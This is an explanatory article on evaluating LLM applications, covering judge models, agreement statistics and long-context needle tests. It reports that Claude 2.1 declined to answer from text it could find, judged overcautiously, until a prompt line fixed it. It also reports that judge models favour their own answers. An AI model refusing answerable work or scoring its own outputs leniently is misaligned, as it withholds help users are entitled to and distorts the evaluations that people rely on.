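There is still some reason to suspect Gemini. GPT-4.1 gave the other agents 75%, 34.4% and 57.6%, and the 34.4% is presumably for Gemini's agent, given the human scores. If so, GPT-4.1 gave a low score to a poor agent that Gemini rated above the average of the rest. Gemini's scores may favour its own style, or Gemini may have missed the same errors as a judge that it made as an agent. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

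Another problem is that the judge prompt is meant for grading how well the agent used its tools, but it has slots only for the user's query and the agent's response. Unless Arize also put the record of tool calls in the response slot, the judges had to infer from the final answer whether the agent had skipped a step. If only the human graders saw this record, part of the difference between their scores and the judges' came from the extra information.

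The intervals also look too narrow. An average of 50 three-way grades would normally have a margin of error of several points, but the interval for Claude's raw gap is 1.4 points wide. Arize may have measured the variation between repeated runs without accounting for how the results would vary with different questions. It describes the results as directional, and 50 questions about films can't support a much stronger claim than that.

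Arize's documentation nevertheless has a firm rule against using the same model for both roles. It cites a 2024 paper by Wataoka and colleagues, who traced self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, and judges tend to score low-perplexity text higher. Hiding the author's name from the judge therefore doesn't solve the problem. Arize's September 2026 guide is less strict, allowing one model in both roles if the developer tests for self-preference. It also warns that switching models doesn't guarantee better judgments.

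Husain, who teaches courses on evaluating AI products, thinks it is usually fine to use the same model for the application and the judge. He argues in hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025) that a judge answering a narrow yes-or-no question is doing a different task from the application. He recommends measuring how many good answers the judge passes and how many bad ones it fails, and considering another model only if the judge disagrees too often with people.

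Husain's approach is reasonable for a team monitoring one application, as long as the labelled answers come from that application, because answers from a different model might not reveal the bias. Using a judge to choose which model should run an application is riskier, because if the judge is also one of the candidates, even a small bias toward its own answers could decide the result.

Husain and Arize also disagree about which model to start with as a judge. Husain recommends starting with the most capable model available and cutting costs once it matches human labels. Arize recommends starting with a cheap, fast model and testing whether a reasoning model does better. Both approaches require human labels.

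### How often do judges agree with people?

The best-known evidence in favour of LLM judges is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023). When GPT-4 chose the better of two chatbot answers, it agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But deciding whether a single answer contains an unsupported claim is a different task. Zheng and colleagues also found that LLM judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they wrote themselves.

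Arize's advice on length bias contradicts itself. *Evaluator Best Practices* tells developers to instruct the judge to ignore length, then recommends cutting instructions such as "don't favor long responses" because models ignore them. A team can check whether length affects its judge by padding some correct answers and seeing whether the verdicts change.

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with human labels, and found that agreement with people varied widely between models and tasks. Good agreement on chatbot preferences is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will do on, for example, medical summaries.

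Some of the disagreement is noise. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on benchmarks, lists causes such as changes in prompt format, models that answer differently each time, and judges that disagree with one another. Repeating a test averages out random variation between runs, but not a bias that appears in every run.

TensorZero, a company that makes tools for LLM applications, says in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents* that a noisy judge can still be useful for comparing agents. If h is, as before, the share of bad answers, r is the judge's recall and f is its false-alarm rate, the judge flags a share f + h(r − f) of answers. A worse agent therefore gets more flags on average, as long as r is greater than f and both are the same for every agent.

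Suppose the judge flags 60% of bad answers (r = 0.6) and 20% of good ones (f = 0.2). It then flags 24% of the answers from an agent that fails 10% of the time, and 28% from one that fails 20% of the time. This ranks the agents correctly, but it takes nearly 1,000 answers from each agent for the four-point difference to reach two standard errors. The ranking also depends on the judge having the same error rates for both agents. If it catches only 30% of the worse agent's failures, perhaps because the same model wrote the answers, it flags 22% of that agent's answers, which makes the worse agent look better.

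### Are ready-made judges measuring the right thing?

A judge can agree with people and still measure something that doesn't matter to users. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, Husain criticises the "counter-productive generic metrics" that most evaluation platforms encourage. Yan similarly complains in *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work* that most off-the-shelf evaluations barely correlate with performance on the application.

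In one of Husain's examples, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but doesn't give a tracking link. Phoenix's faithfulness judge would pass that reply if the records confirmed the shipment, despite the missing link. Husain recommends reading about 100 varied records of real use, writing notes on at least the first 30 without AI suggestions, and grouping the problems before deciding what to measure. Only failures that need human judgment require an LLM judge, and each judge needs 100 to 200 labelled examples.

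Arize similarly warns against writing criteria before looking at real outputs. This warning applies less to a faithfulness judge, which targets a specific failure, than to a broad judge such as Correctness. But even a faithfulness judge is of little use to a team whose application mostly fails in other ways.

### Measuring agreement properly

Arize's *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*, published in July 2026, recommends first having several annotators label the same examples. The team looks at where they disagree, since frequent disagreement may mean that the criteria are unclear, and then compares the judge with each annotator separately. In Arize's example, pairs of people agree 72% of the time on average, and the judge agrees with people 70% of the time. That judge is about as consistent as a person, although 70% would look poor on its own.

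Raw agreement can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose 95 of 100 answers are good, one annotator finds all five bad ones, and another passes everything. They agree on 95%, even though the second annotator caught nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. In this case both are 0.95, so kappa is 0.

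Kappa can also seem too low when annotators agree on most answers. If two annotators each flag five of the same 100 answers, and three answers are flagged by both, they agree on 96% of the answers but kappa is only 0.58. Arize therefore advises against universal cut-offs such as 0.6 and recommends reporting raw agreement, kappa and the number of examples with each label.

Next, the team settles on one reference label per example, either by majority vote or by having an expert resolve disagreements. It then measures the judge's precision and recall against those labels. If the judge's answers vary between runs, the team should also check how often repeated runs give the same answer. Adding failures to the test set makes recall easier to measure but, as with hallucinations, can inflate precision.

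For a simple agreement rate, about 100 examples give a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and about 400 give 5. Arize treats results from around 100 examples as directional, and its LibreEval audits should be read the same way. Its *Evaluator Best Practices* suggests validating a judge on as few as 20 examples, which is enough to find an obvious fault in a prompt but too few to estimate the judge's accuracy.

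Testing a judge on rare failures takes the most data. If 5% of answers fail, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten failures. Husain recommends 30 to 50 failures in the final test set where possible, but even that leaves a wide margin of error. If a judge catches 32 of 40 failures, its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be from about 65% to 90%.

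## Can models find one fact in a long text?

To mark the refund answer unfaithful, a judge has to find the sentence about 30 days. That sentence is the whole reference text in the example, but an application may retrieve dozens of pages. Even if all of them fit in the model's context window, the number of tokens it can take in at once, the model can still overlook the sentence it needs.

### Kamradt's needle in a haystack

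In 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt devised a simple test of this. He took essays by the startup investor Paul Graham (the "haystack") and inserted one unrelated sentence (the "needle") stating that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to sit in Dolores Park with a sandwich. He then asked the model what to do in San Francisco and told it to use only the text provided. He repeated this with haystacks of different lengths and with the needle at different depths, from 0% (the top of the text) to 100% (the bottom).

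Kamradt's charts in *LLM Context Length Testing* cover 15 text lengths and 15 needle depths for GPT-4, up to 128,000 tokens, and 35 of each for Claude 2.1, up to 200,000 tokens. In long texts, GPT-4 began to miss the needle when it was between 10% and 50% of the way down. *The Needle In a Haystack Test* (Dhinakaran and Jolley, 2024), Arize's account of the test and of its own version, reports that the decline started above 64,000 tokens and became steep at 100,000.

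Claude 2.1 retrieved the needle 27% of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's best Claude 2.1 feature suffers the same fate as GPT-4 Turbo* reported that its accuracy started to fall at about 24,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 90,000. The model always succeeded when the needle was the first sentence. Kamradt bunched the depths for Claude towards the two ends of the text, with 20 of the 35 in the first or last tenth, so the 27% is not the chance of finding a fact at a random point in a document.

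Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that the model was reluctant to answer from a sentence that looked out of place. AI Sidequest's *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"* quotes the company's explanation that it had trained Claude 2.1 not to answer when a document doesn't contain enough information to justify the answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, a line inserted into a legal text declares 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day", and Claude declines to recognise the holiday.

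Anthropic responded by beginning Claude's reply with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". This raised the score from 27% to 98%, according to Willison (2023), in *6th December 2023*, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs*. Dhinakaran and Jolley attribute the rise to both the added line and a new needle that matched the subject of the essays. The other accounts suggest that these were separate experiments and that the line alone produced the 98%.

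If so, most of Claude's misses were probably refusals to rely on a sentence it could find. Kamradt's scoring couldn't distinguish these refusals from real failures to find the needle. The difference matters because a developer can fix a refusal with a line in the prompt, but has to use shorter texts if the model loses track of long ones.

### Arize's version

Arize adapted Kamradt's code and made three changes. First, it replaced the sandwich sentence with a random number that changed on every run. According to *Enhancements in Random Number Quiz for Improved Evals Performance*, a post on Arize's community forum, the number had seven digits and the question named a random city, so the question's wording also changed each time. A model couldn't guess the answer, remember it from training or reuse a stored reply.

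Second, Arize used the rails in Phoenix Evals to search the output for the exact number. Kamradt had used GPT-4 to grade Claude's answers, which adds the grader's own mistakes. A string search avoids these and doesn't penalise a wordy reply, but it would also pass a reply that mentions the number and declines to confirm it.

Third, Arize had the models mark a question as unanswerable if they could not retrieve the number, and separately tested how well they recognised such questions. This matters for a chatbot, which should admit that a policy doesn't cover a question instead of inventing a rule. Dhinakaran and Jolley don't discuss any results from this test.

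They tested GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and two models from Mistral AI, Mixtral 8x7B and the smaller Mistral 7B Instruct. GPT-4 and Claude failed on much the same texts as before, long ones with the needle near the beginning. Claude still did badly when a string search replaced the GPT-4 grader, so grading errors probably don't explain its low score in Kamradt's test.

Adding Anthropic's line to the prompt cut Claude's misses from 165 to 74, but Arize could not reproduce the 98%. Dhinakaran and Jolley do not give the number of trials, so we can't calculate accuracy directly from the misses. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists Arize's code as a copy of Kamradt's repository, so his two grid sizes are reasonable guesses for the number of trials.

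| Assumed trials | Accuracy with 165 misses | Accuracy with 74 misses |
|---|---|---|
| 225 (15 lengths × 15 depths) | 27% | 67% |
| 1,225 (35 lengths × 35 depths) | 87% | 94% |

The smaller grid fits better, because Dhinakaran and Jolley describe their result for the original prompt as close to Kamradt's, and 165 misses in 225 trials is a success rate of 27%, the same as his. If Arize used that grid, the added line helped a great deal, but Claude still missed a third of the needles. This is a reconstruction, and Arize may have used a different grid.

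Mixtral did far better than Mistral 7B. Dhinakaran and Jolley link this to Mixtral's "mixture of experts" design, in which the network uses only some of its parts for each token. Comparing two models can't establish that link, especially since Mixtral is also larger. Mixtral accepted only about 32,000 tokens, so it wasn't tested at the lengths where GPT-4 began to fail.

### What the test leaves out

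Arize presented the needle test as a way to evaluate RAG systems, but it doesn't test search or document ranking, because the tester always puts the right sentence in the prompt. In a real application, the search may fail to return the document that contains the answer, such as a refund policy, and even a model with a perfect needle score couldn't then find the answer in its prompt.

The test also makes the fact easy to find. *Validating Middle of Context in GPT-4-128K*, a replication on OpenAI's forum, asks what the most fun thing to do in San Francisco is. The needle repeats most of those words, and nothing else in the essays about startups resembles it. In contrast, a customer's question like "Can I still send this back?" shares hardly any words with a policy on refunds within 30 days of purchase. Copying out a number also requires no reasoning.

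In *Multi Needle in a Haystack*, Gola (2024) made the task harder for GPT-4 by hiding up to ten pizza ingredients in the text and asking for all of them. Gola works at LangChain, which sells a competing evaluation platform. In one run with ten ingredients hidden in 24,800 tokens, GPT-4 named only the last four in the text. It began to miss ingredients near the start of the document at around 25,000 tokens, compared with about 73,000 when a single fact was hidden. GPT-4 did even worse when it had to give the first letter of each ingredient, which takes very little reasoning. Gola ran each condition only three times, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the token thresholds.

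For Arize's follow-up, *Evaluating the Generation Stage in RAG*, Jolley and Dhinakaran compared how well GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus used retrieved facts. The tasks included modulo operations, which find the remainder after a division. The models generally did well with short texts but made more small mistakes as the texts grew. Asking GPT-4 to explain its answers improved them considerably. A model that returns the wrong remainder may still have copied the number correctly, so a needle test would not have revealed the problem.

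*LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024) found that a model's recall varies with the content of the prompt, so testing one needle in one set of essays gives a narrow sample. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), who built a broader benchmark for long texts, argued that it was unclear whether needle tests reflect real applications. In a 2024 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Dhinakaran similarly treated needle tests as a way to help choose a model, not as evidence that an application works.

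The early scores are out of date, since leading models had near-perfect results on the standard test by 2025. The test is still available in Inspect Evals' *Needle in a Haystack (NIAH)*, part of a UK government evaluation suite. Developers can now learn very little from a high score, although a low one would still be a warning.

### Harder needles

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on needle tasks that couldn't be solved by matching words alone. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits from a finding that models do better with short, well-chosen texts, but it published its code. In tests of long texts, the longer task is often also the harder one. To avoid this, Chroma kept the question and needle fixed and changed only the amount of other text around them, using eight lengths and 11 needle positions for each combination.

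In one experiment, Chroma wrote eight needles that all answered the same question but varied in how similar they were to it. It measured the similarity by converting the question and each needle into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and comparing their directions. In short texts, the stronger models could match even the least similar needles to the question. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for those needles than for the close matches. Since the models had matched the same needles in short texts, the drop came from the extra length rather than the difficulty of the question.

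Another experiment added distractors, sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and one distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer texts. Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. An accuracy score counts both responses as wrong, though most companies would prefer a chatbot that replies that it can't find the refund period to one that gives the wrong period.

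Needle position made no notable difference in Chroma's tests, although it had mattered a lot in 2023. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences than when the essays were intact. Chroma offers no firm explanation. The result suggests caution about tests that use jumbled filler, because real documents are coherent and may be harder.

The most realistic part of the study used LongMemEval, a set of questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Chroma asked the models 306 questions twice, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Letting models reason before answering improved results with both versions, but they still did better with the short one. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't contain the dates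 it needed, although it did.

Newer models do well on at least one difficult variant of this task. In *HALC-Bench* (updated August 2026), Dilmegani reports a test by AIMultiple, the firm that compared Phoenix, Weave and Opik. Models get a question about a metric that the target document doesn't contain, and the test measures whether they invent evidence for it. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but the comparison is uneven because it ran in an "agentic" setup, which probably let it use tools.

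GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by about three answers out of 204, while Opus's shortfall is too large to be chance. A model could get full marks by replying "not found" to every question, so such scores are informative only alongside a test in which the fact is present. Arize had paired the two kinds of test in 2024.

### Do judges cope with long reference texts?

Judging an answer is harder than finding one fact in a long text. To pass an answer, the judge has to find support for every claim, and to fail one, it has to establish that at least one claim has no support anywhere in the text. If the judge overlooks a supporting sentence, it flags a sound answer, and if it mistakes a distractor for support, such as a 60-day refund period that applies only to members, it passes a hallucination.

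Small reading errors add up over a long answer. Suppose a judge finds the support for any one claim 98% of the time, which would look excellent as a needle score, and its misses are independent. It will find support for every claim in a sound ten-claim answer only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰), and will wrongly flag the other 18% of such answers. If 9% of answers are hallucinated and the judge catches 80% of those, its precision is about 0.30.

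Arize's published benchmarks offer little evidence on whether models can find one fact in a long text, because most of the reference texts in LibreEval are under 500 tokens, closer to Chroma's 300-token prompts than to its 113,000-token ones. Length also matters more for Arize's current relevance judge than for the previous one, which judged one document at a time.

Outside evidence suggests that length does affect hallucination detectors. In *HalluMix*, Emery, Goitia and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on examples from several tasks and subject areas, and found that performance differed substantially between short and long contexts. The best detector overall, with an accuracy of 0.82, was a product of Quotient AI, where all four authors worked. That is a reason for caution about the ranking, but less so about the finding on length, which did not obviously favor their product.

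A team can measure how longer reference texts affect its judge by taking labelled examples with short texts, adding documents that neither support nor contradict the answers, and running the judge again. The correct labels stay the same, so if verdicts change more often than they do between repeated runs on the short texts, the added documents are the likely cause. Other pages from the same search work better than random text because they contain the kind of near-matches found in live use.
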